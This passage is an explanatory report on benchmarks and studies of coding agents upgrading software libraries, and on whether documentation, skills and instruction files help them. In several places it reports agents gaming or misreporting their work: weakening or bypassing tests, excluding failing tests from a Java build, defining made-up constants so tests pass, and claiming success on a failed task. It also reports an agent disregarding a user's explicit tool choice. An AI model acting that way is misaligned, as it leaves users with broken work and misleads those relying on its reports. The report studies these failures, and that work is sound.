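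For DEPBENCH they therefore split every pull request into the version change, the repair to the program, and the changes to the tests. One of their examples is js-wacz, a JavaScript project that uses the library glob to find files. Dependabot raised glob from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3, and a developer then changed these lines:

```javascript
// glob 8
import glob from 'glob'
for (const file of glob.sync(path)) {

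// glob 10
import { globSync } from 'glob'
for (const file of globSync(path)) {
```

The developer made the same change in a test, which also used `glob.sync`. The researchers then ran the project in four states, and kept the task only if all four gave the required result:

| Library | Program | Tests | Required result | What the opposite result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glob 8 | old | old | pass | The project was already broken |
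| glob 10 | old | new | fail | The upgrade needed no repair |
| glob 10 | repaired | new | pass | The developer's repair does not work, or the test setup is faulty |
| glob 8 | repaired | new | fail | The repair works without the upgrade |

The old program fails with glob 10 because its import no longer matches what the library offers, and the repaired program fails with glob 8 because `globSync` does not exist yet. Requiring the repaired program to fail with the old library removes bug fixes that shared a pull request with a version change, since a bug fix would normally pass with either version. It also removes repairs written to work with both versions, such as the Android code that checks the phone's version before choosing a call.

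The four states show that both the upgrade and the repair were necessary, but the tests may still check for changes that the upgrade didn't require. Suppose the js-wacz developer had also reworded an error message and tested for the new wording. All four states would still have given the required result, but an agent that upgraded glob perfectly and kept the old message would have failed.

### Half the upgrades at best

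Luo and colleagues ran three models in up to four harnesses, once per task. The last three columns count the runs in which the agent took each step:

| Model and harness | Passed (of 203) | Looked up documentation | Inspected the installed library | Ran tests or a build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Copilot CLI | 100 | 18 | 151 | 169 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 99 | 97 | 172 | 189 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenCode | 81 | 72 | 155 | 161 |
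| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 70 | 47 | 178 | 193 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | 88 | 21 | 167 | 168 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 84 | 79 | 180 | 186 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenCode | 79 | 53 | 161 | 169 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Copilot CLI | 57 | 48 | 77 | 130 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Code | 57 | 120 | 135 | 197 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 53 | 59 | 87 | 115 |

The best pass rate was 49.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 56%. Sixty-five of the tasks were solved by none of the ten pairings. JavaScript was harder than Java. Half of the JavaScript tasks were solved by none of the four GPT-5.5 pairings, compared with 16 of the 65 Java tasks.

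Tasks were also harder when the developers had changed the tests in several ways at once. All four GPT-5.5 pairings failed on 29 of 55 such tasks, compared with 8 of 47 tasks where only test data or setup had changed. One task upgraded OpenAI's JavaScript library from version 3 to 4, which changed both how a program creates a client and how it requests a reply. The held-out test used a stand-in for the new client, so an agent that corrected only the import line would fail.

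GPT-5.5 completed 30 more tasks in its best harness than in its worst, and Java tasks accounted for 16 of that difference. Some of the gap came from installation or build failures and timeouts rather than faulty repairs. GPT-5.5 had 38 installation or build failures in Claude Code and 9 in Copilot CLI, and it ran out of time in 21 runs in Claude Code and 10 in Copilot CLI. The gap between best and worst harness was only nine tasks for Claude Opus 4.8 and four for Gemini. The model and harness pairings also differed in their tools, reasoning settings and limits, so the results do not show which part of a harness made the difference.

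A harness does not always matter this much. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 tasks, removing the file-editing tools, removing the shell, or using a year-old release changed the number of passes by at most one. Those experiments changed parts of a single harness, while Luo and colleagues swapped whole harnesses. The newer model may also cope better with missing tools.

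### Reading about the library or looking inside it

The agents examined the installed library's functions or source code (in 77 to 180 runs, depending on the pairing) more often than they looked up documentation, release notes or a migration guide (in 18 to 120 runs).

Agents that looked things up more often did not tend to pass more tasks. GPT-5.5 looked something up in 18 runs in Copilot CLI and 97 in Codex, but passed almost the same number of tasks in each. Gemini passed 57 tasks in both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, though it made 48 lookups in one and 120 in the other. Model-harness pairings that inspected the library more often did tend to pass more tasks, but mainly because Gemini rarely inspected it in two of its harnesses and was the weakest model in all of them. Among the GPT-5.5 pairings, the one that inspected the library most often passed the fewest tasks.

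These counts don't show whether documentation helps. An agent may search because a task is hard, and it may not find the right page or use what it reads. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by running GPT-5.4 in Codex with its normal instructions and again with instructions that encouraged web searches. Its score on migration tasks rose from 44.4% to 48.6%. When they added search tools to another harness, OpenHands, five of the eight models they tested improved on migration and three got worse, with changes between −2.3 and +5.0 points. In one failed case, the agent assumed when searching that the project used a newer version of the web framework Django than it supported, and then wrote code that was incompatible with the older version.

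### An identifier changed in only some places

Luo and colleagues describe two upgrades in detail. In renoglaab, a Go project, the agents had to upgrade a client library for GitLab, a code-hosting service, from version 0.161.1 to 1.2.0. The new version changed the type of IDs from `int` to `int64`. Go treats these as different types even on machines where they are the same size, so a programmer has to follow each ID through the project and decide where to change the type.

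GPT-5.5 made the change in the part of the project that talks to GitLab, in both Codex and Copilot CLI. But in both runs, it left a helper function that converted the numbers back to the old type:

```go
func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int      // the agents' version
func listProjectMergeRequests(...) []int64    // the developer's version
```

The held-out test failed because it compared a list containing the `int64` number 1 with a list containing the `int` number 1. Luo and colleagues treat this as a typical incomplete migration. But under the library's migration guide, which they quote, programmers can either update the code that uses the numbers or "cast it to an `int` instead", which is what the helper did. Converting is riskier, since on some machines an `int` is too small for the largest numbers. Still, the agents' repair may have worked for this project, and it failed the test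 because the developer had chosen the other option.

### An upgrade that restored the old behaviour

The second upgrade involved ArcadeDB, a database that supports the Gremlin query language. The agents had to move its Gremlin library from version 3.7.4 to 3.8.0. ArcadeDB's old test added one to the largest number that Java's `long` type can hold (9,223,372,036,854,775,807) and expected the result to wrap round to a large negative number, as it does in ordinary Java code. In version 3.8.0 the same sum raises a "long overflow" error, which the library's upgrade guide lists as a breaking change.

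GPT-5.5, again in both Codex and Copilot CLI, added or altered code in ArcadeDB to restore the old result. The held-out test expected the error, so both attempts failed. Luo and colleagues do not explain why the agents did this. The old test was still in the project, and an agent that ran it after the upgrade would have seen it fail and might have thought the upgrade had broken something that needed fixing. The agents had access to online documentation, but they could have learned that the change was deliberate only from the upgrade guide.

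The standard instruction was to upgrade the library, and it did not specify whether the project should keep its old behaviour or adopt the library's new one. Some users would want the old behaviour, for example if other programs depended on it. In this case the new behaviour is safer, because a wrapped sum is a wrong answer with no warning. An agent could still have reported the conflict instead of quietly overriding the library.

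### How the other attempts failed

Luo and colleagues had two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, label all 1,262 failed runs, and a third, GPT-6 Astra, settle disagreements. A run could have several labels:

| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete migration | 460 | 36.5% |
| Wrong behaviour after the upgrade | 397 | 31.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the problem | 361 | 28.6% |
| Installation or build failure | 215 | 17.0% |
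| Ran out of time | 187 | 14.8% |
| No upgrade attempted | 154 | 12.2% |
| Error in the harness or test environment | 74 | 5.9% |
| Weakened or bypassed tests | 71 | 5.6% |

The two labelling models agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The three most common labels are within eight percentage points of one another, so their order is uncertain. It is clearer that failures to run the job properly were concentrated in a few pairings. Gemini in OpenCode made no upgrade at all in 70 of its 150 failed runs, compared with 1 of 103 for GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI.

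The researchers used these findings to write DepUpgrader, a skill (a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a kind of task). The agent first confirms which version it is upgrading to. For each change, it then records the old API, the new API, the required edit, and evidence from that version's documentation or the installed library. It searches the whole project for affected code and edits every place consistently. After the last edit, it runs the tests and searches again for old calls.

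With DepUpgrader, GPT-5.5 passed 115 of the 203 tasks in Copilot CLI, up from 100, and 105 in Codex, up from 99. Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for either gain, and the Codex gain is small enough to be chance. They also wrote the skill after studying failures on the same tasks, so it may help less on other projects. Since the skill combines research, searching and testing, the results do not show which of these helped. The Copilot CLI result suggests that some of the earlier failures were avoidable with the same model and tools, but 88 upgrades still failed there.

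### Why other benchmarks give different scores

Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026), in *TimeMachine-bench*, asked agents to make old Python projects work with newer packages. In the benchmarks of May, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *FreshBrew*, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, agents move projects from Java 8 to Java 17, which often requires new library versions as well. *SWE-Chain* (2026) covers a different job, in which the agent writes a library's own next release. The best results range from about half to nearly all:

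| Study | What the agent has to do | Best agent | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Upgrade a library and pass held-out tests | GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI | 49% of 203 tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Adapt a project to an upgraded library | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 49% of migration tasks |
| Fujii and colleagues | Pass visible tests with packages from July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% of 100 projects |
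| *SWE-Chain* | Write successive releases of a library | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 61% of tests for new behaviour |
| May and colleagues | Move to Java 17 and keep the tests effective | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% of 228 projects |
| Liu and colleagues | Move to Java 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% of 300 projects |

Fujii and colleagues' system hides every Python package version released after a chosen date, so the normal installer builds the environment a developer would have had then. They ran each project's tests with packages from around the date of its last recorded change, and again with packages and a Python version from July 31, 2025. Of the projects whose tests passed in the older environment, 36.8% had at least one failure in the newer one. This shows how common breakage is when nobody maintains a project, though the time between the two dates varied.

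One of the researchers picked 100 of the failing projects that a person could repair within two hours by editing only the program. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 99 of them and GPT-5 repaired 91. Llama 3.3, the weakest of the 11 models, repaired 52. These scores are much higher than the scores on DEPBENCH, although the models are older. The projects needed small changes (a median of two lines), and an expert could fix 64 of them in under 15 minutes.

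The agents could also run the tests that decided their score, up to ten times. In one project, the first error came from `append`, a method for adding rows to a table, which the pandas library had removed in favour of `pd.concat`. After the agent fixed that, the next run showed that pandas no longer accepted two of the options for reading files. By contrast, the visible tests in DEPBENCH reflect the old version of the library and can mislead an agent, as the Gremlin test may have done.

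An agent can also pass the visible tests without making a real repair. Another project used the library pysnmp, which had moved some constants to a different module. Claude Sonnet 4 tried several possible locations, then defined made-up constants with the same names, and the tests passed. Fujii and colleagues also compared each agent's edits with a minimal human repair. On average, 78% of the lines that Claude Sonnet 4 changed were also in the human repair, counting failed projects as zero. For GPT-5 the figure was 54%, partly because it often repeated lines by mistake.

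May and colleagues built their Java benchmark to catch agents that pass by removing tests. A migration counts only if the project compiles, all the original tests pass, and coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, falls by no more than five percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the tests in 63.2% of projects and also met the coverage condition in 52.3%, a difference of about 25 projects. The researchers separately checked 50 attempts and found that coverage drops of more than five points always came from cheating. For example, Gemini changed one project's settings to exclude the two tests that failed.

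Requiring agents to keep every original test makes sense for a change of Java version, which should normally not change a program's results, but it would misjudge some library upgrades. Under this rule, the agents' repair of ArcadeDB, which restored the old sums, could pass, while the developer's repair would fail because it changed the test.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, the success rate depended heavily on what counted as a finished upgrade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 97.7% of the 300 projects to compile with Java 17, but only 71.7% also passed their tests. Success fell to 15.3% when projects also had to use the latest major version of every common library. The agent's instructions had not mentioned library versions, and adding a sentence that asked for the latest ones raised that rate to 45.7%.

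Both Java studies also tried OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rewriting rules. It completed 7.0% of the migrations in FreshBrew and 16.3% in MigrationBench. Its makers intended it to save developers time rather than to finish the work alone. Fixed rules were more useful when Liu and colleagues combined them with an agent. A simple program first updated the version numbers, and the agent then repaired what broke. This approach matched their best result and made 11% fewer model calls than an agent that looked up the versions itself.

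SWE-Chain contains 155 release steps for nine Python packages. At each step, the agent receives a description of the next release and implements it on top of its own earlier work, without web search. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour and GPT-5.5 passed 57.5%, both with one chance to fix errors that stopped the tests from running. Since the description states what to build, the scores depend less on recalling a library change than on carrying out many changes without breaking older features.

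For one series of releases of the testing library pytest, the researchers compared raw release notes and linked discussions with a rewritten description of the expected behaviour and limits. With the rewritten description, Claude Opus 4.7's success on tests for new behaviour rose from 44.5% to 66.1%, and it broke far fewer existing features, so raw release notes may be poor guidance even when they are accurate. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) extends this step-by-step approach to projects that use a framework, such as CityVoice, which the agent must upgrade from version 4.0 of the web framework Rails to 8.1.

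### Outdated knowledge or unfinished work?

DEPBENCH has no failure label for outdated knowledge. An agent that misses a call may not know that the call changed, or may know and fail to find the call. Luo and colleagues also do not compare upgrades released before and after the models' training cutoffs. The evidence about the cause is therefore indirect, and most of it points to unfinished or mistaken work.

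The agents usually suspected a breaking change, even in runs that failed. GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI stated such a suspicion in 181 runs but passed only 100 tasks, so at least 81 of its 103 failures came in runs where it suspected a change. For Codex, the same calculation gives at least 92 of 104. The agents may have suspected the wrong change or thought of it too late, but in most failures they had some idea that the library might have changed.

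Agents also fail on changes that are old enough for the models to have learned. Glob 10 and version 4 of OpenAI's library came out in 2023, well before the models in DEPBENCH. One series of upgrades in SWE-Chain takes Jinja2, a library for producing web pages, from version 2.8 to version 2.10.3, which came out in 2019. This series was among the easiest, but the agents still passed less than 70% of the tests for new behaviour on average.

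Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of missing knowledge. Some library versions were too recent or obscure for the model to recall, so they gave the agent a tool for looking up the latest suitable version of each library. With the tool, the agent succeeded on 160 projects (53.3%), up from 137 (45.7%). The tool supplied only version numbers, so the agent may still have lacked knowledge of the APIs in those versions, which could explain some of the remaining 140 failures.

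The pysnmp constants are a clearer case of missing knowledge, since the agent searched for their new location and gave up. In another project that used pysnmp, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained that the library had replaced one of its modules, and it updated the calls. A model can know about one change in a library and not another, which makes it hard for an agent to tell when a migration is complete. Outdated knowledge can then look like careless work, because the agent updates every call it knows has changed and stops.

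May and colleagues found that the main cause of failure differed between models. More than 70% of the failures of DeepSeek-V3, one of the weakest models they tested, were basic problems such as repeating the same step or inventing commands. When GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, the cause was more often incompatible Java APIs or conflicts between library versions. As agents get better at using their tools, gaps in their knowledge of particular library changes may therefore cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

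### Results with newer models

Newer versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are out, but they seem to have no published DEPBENCH results. Luo and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, only to label failures. Their 49% figure therefore applies to agents using models from the first half of 2026, and current agents probably do better.

The nearest evidence for newer models comes from larger migrations. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 projects. The agents had to replace a whole programming language, framework, platform or build system, for example by rewriting a C library in Rust. They worked for 6 to 30 hours without internet access, but could run the original program to see what it did.

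A model first checked whether the agent had really replaced the old technology. The researchers then ran a fixed set of thousands of tests per project, and six other agents searched for differences that the tests had missed. Only 28 of 520 runs passed all of these checks. Among the 340 runs in which the agent had replaced the old technology, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed tests, but 26% passed them all. Hong and colleagues count a single wrong result as a failure because other programs may depend on that result.

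These tasks are much larger than a library upgrade, so the 5% success rate does not predict how agents will do on DEPBENCH. But the agents could check any result against the original program, so they did not have to recall how it behaved. Many still stopped within 1% of a correct migration. A GitLab client that uses the new type in most places but the old one in a helper function falls short in the same way.

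## Does giving agents documentation or written guidance help?

An agent has no reason to look up a change it doesn't suspect, and even if it does suspect one, it may dismiss the idea. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes such a case from tests on the SharePoint Framework (SPFx), a toolkit for extending the company's SharePoint software.

Developers had long started SPFx projects with a generator, using the command `yo @microsoft/sharepoint`. Before the general release of its replacement, a new command-line tool, Microsoft tested whether agents would use it. When asked to set up a new project, the agent wrote the old command from memory. When the testers explicitly told it to use the new tool, it treated the request as imprecise and used the old one anyway. In one evaluation, the model's reasoning was roughly that a standalone tool might have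 come out, but the established one was still standard.

Microsoft blames the training data, which has ten years of tutorials for the old tool and about six months of material for the new one. It also suspects that a model may read a name like "SPFx CLI" as a description of the tool it already knows. The June 2026 article does not separate these explanations. It also doesn't name the model or report the number of runs or the success rate, so it is evidence that agents can fail in this way, but not of how often they do.

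### Four ways for documentation to reach an agent

Web search depends the most on the agent, which has to decide to search, find a page for the right version, and trust that page over its own memory. An agent that does search can still stop too early. In a later Microsoft test, an agent upgrading SPFx to version 1.22.2 fetched the release notes for 1.22, noticed that the numbers differed, and did not read the notes for every release in between.

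A documentation service stores the documentation of many libraries and returns short passages in reply to a question. One popular service is Context7, made by the company Upstash. Anthropic's page for the Context7 plugin lists 417,801 installs. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. A lookup has three steps:

1. The agent calls `resolve-library-id` with a library's name and gets back an identifier, such as `/vercel/next.js`.
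2. It calls `query-docs` with that identifier and a question. It can add a version, as in `/vercel/next.js/v14.3.0-canary.87`.
3. Context7 searches its stored passages, ranks them with a second model, and returns the best ones for the agent to read.

Context7 builds its collection from code repositories and documentation websites that people submit, and library owners can choose which folders and older versions to include. A lookup helps only if the agent makes the call and asks for the installed version, the stored copy is recent, and the ranking keeps the passage about the change. The agent also writes the query, so it may ask about the old function if that is the only one it considers. Upstash, which makes Context7, suggests that users add "use context7" to their prompts, which leaves the decision to do a lookup to the user.

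In Upstash's own benchmark of Context7, Claude Haiku looked up answers to more than 80 questions, and Claude Sonnet rated how useful the returned passages were. The benchmark did not test whether the resulting code worked. *Context7 Without Context Bloat* (Josh and Akar) reports that moving the ranking to Upstash's servers cut the average amount of returned text from about 9,700 tokens to 3,300. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes one agent that, without Context7, left out the `bedrock/` prefix that a model's name required.

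An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md (or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code), sits in the project's main folder. The harness shows it to the model throughout the session, so the agent doesn't have to decide to load it. But somebody has to write it and keep it current, and a longer file gives the model more tokens to process on every task. If the file only lists where the documentation is, the agent still has to open the right page.

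An agent loads a skill's full instructions only if it judges from a short description that they are relevant. This judgement can fail in two ways. Microsoft's *How to measure AI agent extension effectiveness* (2026) notes that a harness may cut off a long description. The description may also use different words from the user. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a developer asks an agent to "set up authentication", and the agent does not connect this with a tool named `configure-identity-provider`.

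### Instruction files compared with skills

The best-known comparison comes from Vercel, the company that makes the web framework Next.js. In Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026), its engineers tested an agent on features of Next.js 16 that were missing from models' training data, such as `connection()` and `forbidden()`:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
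|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill containing the documentation | 53% |
| The skill and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. With an added instruction, it used the skill more than 95% of the time, but the results depended on the instruction's wording. When the engineers told the agent that it must invoke the skill, it wrote one page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's settings. When they told it to explore the project first, it got both right.

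The agent still failed a fifth of the tasks with the skill loaded, so forgetting to load it was only part of the problem. Vercel's explanation is that an agent doesn't have to decide whether or when to read a file that is always in its context. But the AGENTS.md file also told the agent to prefer the documentation to what it had learned in training, and that instruction may have helped as much as keeping the file in context. Vercel does not name the model or give the number of tasks. The percentages are all consistent with 19 tasks, which would make each task worth about five percentage points. Vercel benefits when agents write good Next.js code by any method, and its engineers had expected the skill to do better.

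The Next.js team has since published results for many agents, with and without the file. These are six of them:

| Model | Without AGENTS.md | With AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (April 2026) | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April 2026) | 43% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (current) | 82% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (current) | 93% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (current) | 100% | 100% |

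Of the 16 current agents on the list, five passed every task without the file, and ten of the other eleven improved with it. Scores for superseded agents may be too low in both columns, because the team does not rerun those agents and counts tasks added since then as failures. The scoring is lenient for all agents, since a task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. In Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers another web framework, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 97% of the tasks overall but only 84% on the first try.

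The newest models may do well without the file because they learned Next.js 16 in training. They may also find the documentation themselves, since the framework now installs a copy alongside its code. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

Vercel changed Next.js in response to its findings. When version 16.3 detects a coding agent, it adds a block to AGENTS.md that begins "This is NOT the Next.js you know" and directs the agent to the installed documentation. Vercel also withdrew the skills that only explained the framework and kept those for multi-step tasks.

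The evidence for those remaining skills is thin. Next.js' *test*, a note attached to a code change around the start of September 2026, reports one run of Claude Opus 4.8 per condition on each of two upgrades. On the first, the agent met three of six criteria without help, three with the installed documentation and six with a skill. But the criteria included a testing procedure that the skill prescribed, so an agent without the skill could migrate the page and still lose marks. On the second, the grading model gave the unaided agent seven out of seven, but the developers found support for only five when they read the transcript. They had not checked the documentation and skill runs this way.

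Google's test of a skill for its Gemini API was also lenient. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, gave Gemini models 117 programming prompts and failed any answer that used one of Google's old libraries. The code did not have to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28% of the prompts without the skill and at least 95% in every category with it. The skill names the current library, so the test mainly measured whether the models followed that advice. The models could also fetch documentation only when they had the skill. Google makes the models, the libraries and the skill. Schmid and McDonald warn that skills can go out of date in users' projects.

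### Changing an agent's plan

Microsoft followed its June account with a test that gives numbers. In Microsoft's *Behind SPFx Dev Skills* (2026), GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to upgrade an SPFx project from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.2. The testers ran each condition five times. Without any guidance, every project built and ran, but the upgrades were incomplete:

| Checks passed over five runs | No guidance | Skill | Skill and Context7 | Told to use the upgrade tool |
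|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package versions | 34/50 | 40/50 | 39/50 | 50/50 |
| Configuration | 38/85 | 46/85 | 47/85 | 83/85 |
| Idiomatic use | 7/10 | 10/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 |

The skill, which instructed the agent to verify facts in official documentation, helped a little and cut token use by about 9%. Context7 added almost nothing, and the agent never called it in three of the five runs. The large improvement came from an existing program that uses fixed rules to work out the changes between two versions, but the agent did worse on idiomatic use when it had this program.

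The agent did not use that program on its own, even though a tip in the release notes recommended it. According to Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026), the agent had formed a plan before it opened the page and treated the tip as optional. The testers intercepted its web requests and served altered versions of the page. Moving the tip, rewording it and adding the exact command all failed to get the agent to use the program. They then put a warning before the tip that updating the main package file alone would make the build fail, and removed a link to detailed manual instructions. With these changes, the agent used the program in all five runs. When they restored the manual instructions, it used the program in none. After they rewrote those instructions to explain the changes and refer readers to the program, the agent again used it in all five runs,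 and the projects passed all 85 configuration checks.

In this test, the agent changed its behaviour when warned that its current plan would fail, but not when told of a better option. The unaided projects had all built successfully, so the plan it abandoned may not have failed as predicted, and a false warning might work just as well.

Microsoft maintains SPFx and publishes the skill, which could bias its report, though it also describes many ideas that failed. A greater concern is that its staff tested more than a dozen variations on the same upgrade, with few runs of each, so the page that did best may not work as well for other tasks and models.

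### What happens without API documentation

In *Agent-Diff* (2026), Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson of Minerva University put documentation directly into the prompt, so models didn't have to decide whether to look it up. The researchers built copies of four online services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar) and gave nine models 224 office tasks, such as filing documents or scheduling meetings. The models wrote code that called each service's API. Each model tried every task three times under each of three conditions: no documentation, documentation for the service in use, and documentation for all four services.

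A task counted as passed only if the agent made every required change and no others. Giving agents the relevant documentation raised the pass rate by 7.0 points on average. A second score, which gave partial credit and more weight to longer tasks, rose by 2.4 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that documentation helped agents finish simple tasks but did less for complex ones.

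Documentation helped most where the models had learned least in training. In July 2025, after most of the models' training cutoffs, Box introduced an API for hubs, which are collections of files. The documentation raised the partial-credit score by 19.0 points on the 13 hub tasks and by 3.4 points on the other 35 Box tasks. In one hub task, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature without documentation, got empty replies and reported success anyway. With the documentation, it called the right functions and completed the task. Scores on the hub tasks were also lower without documentation, which left more room for improvement. But DeepSeek-v3.2 and Devstral gained about 31 points on the hub tasks, while their scores on the other Box tasks fell slightly. This fits the idea that documentation mainly fills gaps in what models learned in training.

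Adding the other three services' documentation raised the pass rate by almost as much, 6.8 points. On Linear, however, five models seemed to get lower partial-credit scores, perhaps because the extra text distracted them.

These results concern online services rather than libraries. The hub API was also a new addition, so its documentation supplied missing information and did not have to override outdated usage the agent had already learned. The results are best read as showing what documentation can do once it is in an agent's context, at least for models from around 2025.

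### A plugin-upgrade skill and its grading errors

A skill's measured benefit can depend on a few tasks and on the grader. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a skill for upgrading plugins in the DSH framework. For each of 16 migration problems, the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote two reports of advice with the skill and two without. It did not have to carry out the repairs. A model from the same family then graded the 64 reports.

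The average score rose 4.92 points, from 93.83 to 98.75 out of 100. One task gained 42.5 points, and without it the average gain was 2.42. That task's marking scheme partly rewarded matching the problem to the skill's own reference cards, which gave an agent with those cards an advantage. Eight tasks had perfect scores in both conditions, and two scored lower.

When Liu and colleagues reviewed ten of the reports, they found some grading errors that favored reports written with the skill and others that favored reports written without it. One report written with the skill proposed a check to keep file requests inside a particular folder. The check accepted `..`, which means the folder above, but the grader gave it full marks for safety. Correcting the error lowered the report's score from 90 to 80. A report written without the skill had received 87.5 even though its advice misdescribed how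 the framework handles events, and the review lowered its score to 62.5.

In a third case, the agent suggested shutting down a component so that a program could exit. The grader took marks off because the marking scheme required a different repair, but the researchers confirmed in a small reconstruction that the agent's suggestion could work.

The corrections and two new graders gave these results:

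| Grading | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.92 | 0.31 to 10.86 |
| Folder error corrected | 4.61 | −0.23 to 10.63 |
| All reviewed reports corrected | 5.39 | 0.00 to 11.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.63 | 3.44 to 19.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.09 | 1.56 to 11.09 |

All five estimates are positive, but the size of the gain is uncertain, and the corrected intervals reach or cross zero. The researchers did not tell the new graders which reports were written with the skill, but 18 of those 32 reports mentioned it, so the graders could often tell. Agents also used 3.87 times as many tokens with the skill. Its developers built the tasks and the skill from overlapping material, and they did not test an agent that had the same facts as plain documentation. The gain may therefore come mostly from the facts rather than the skill's instructions.

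### When guidance costs more than it adds

Independent tests of general guidance have found much smaller effects than the framework makers did. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested four agents on 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. These files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. On the same tasks, model-written files lowered it by 2 points and raised costs by 23%. The agents followed the instructions, often by exploring and testing more, but this didn't help them solve more tasks. Most such files describe a project that the agent can inspect, whereas Vercel's file pointed the agent to facts that the model lacked.

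Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 98 public skills in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, using 3,920 pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without. They loaded each skill explicitly so that agents could not overlook it, but the average score rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. Six skills had a statistically significant effect, of which four helped and two did harm. With 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about five such results.

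The most convincing benefit came from a skill that led agents to use Viper, the configuration library the tasks expected. It raised scores by 17.7 points and helped in all four pairings of model and harness. A skill for asynchronous programming lowered scores by 17.0 points, partly because agents copied its templates and put files in the wrong places. Han and colleagues had used a model to write the tasks from the skills, which should have favoured the skills. Apparently, a skill that matches the task is not enough to raise scores if the agent can already do the work.

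When a skill does help, evaluators still need to rule out that it fits only their own tasks, a doubt that also applies to DepUpgrader. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) uses a different control. It compares 31 web development skills with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the value of the advice from the effect of a longer prompt. The skills' rankings carried over poorly from one model to another, and losses occurred mostly on easy tasks. Rules about what to avoid helped more than long examples, which is consistent with the warning that worked in Microsoft's test.

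Newer models may need less help, so a skill that was once worth including can become unnecessary overhead. *Don't Ship Skills Without Evals* (Schmid, 2026) recommends small, repeatable tests, partly to find out when a skill can be retired.

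## What happens when the documentation is wrong or out of date?

A skill or instruction file that helps an agent today can mislead it after the next release. Library documentation goes out of date in the same way, and maintainers also make mistakes in it. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such mistakes, reports that developers commonly cause them by changing the code and forgetting to update the documentation. Outdated documentation raises no error, so it can stay in place for years.

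### How documentation goes wrong

Documentation may lack an entry, as PyTorch's did for `torch.Size` until version 2.4. When Cipollone and colleagues built LibEvoBench, they compared each library's documentation index with the functions in the installed package. They could not resolve disagreements between the two for 3.4% of the entries in their version tables.

Documentation can keep names and examples after the code they refer to has changed or been removed. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (Tan, Wagner and Treude, 2022) gives an example from glog, a Google logging library. In June 2018 its developers renamed the build setting `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE` to `DGLOG_GFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, but an installation guide kept the old name. When the researchers reported this, the maintainer deleted the guide.

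Descriptions of parameters can be wrong even when every name is right. *Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (2024) looks for mistakes in the documented rules about which parameter values work together. It reports 14 such mistakes, 11 of which the libraries' developers confirmed.

An agent can also read accurate text about the wrong version. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a case at Supabase, a database company. After its developers moved their dashboard to version 19 of the web library React, an incorrect skill file was in place for 13 days. It listed the dashboard as using React 18 and included an instruction for agents to skip React 19 patterns.

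Finally, maintainers may change an API without announcing it. Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, studied web APIs, which programs call over the internet. They found 251 versions with breaking changes, and for 87.3% of these, the previous version had marked nothing as deprecated. Unannounced changes are worse for users of a web service than for users of a library, who can stay on the old version.

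### How common are these errors?

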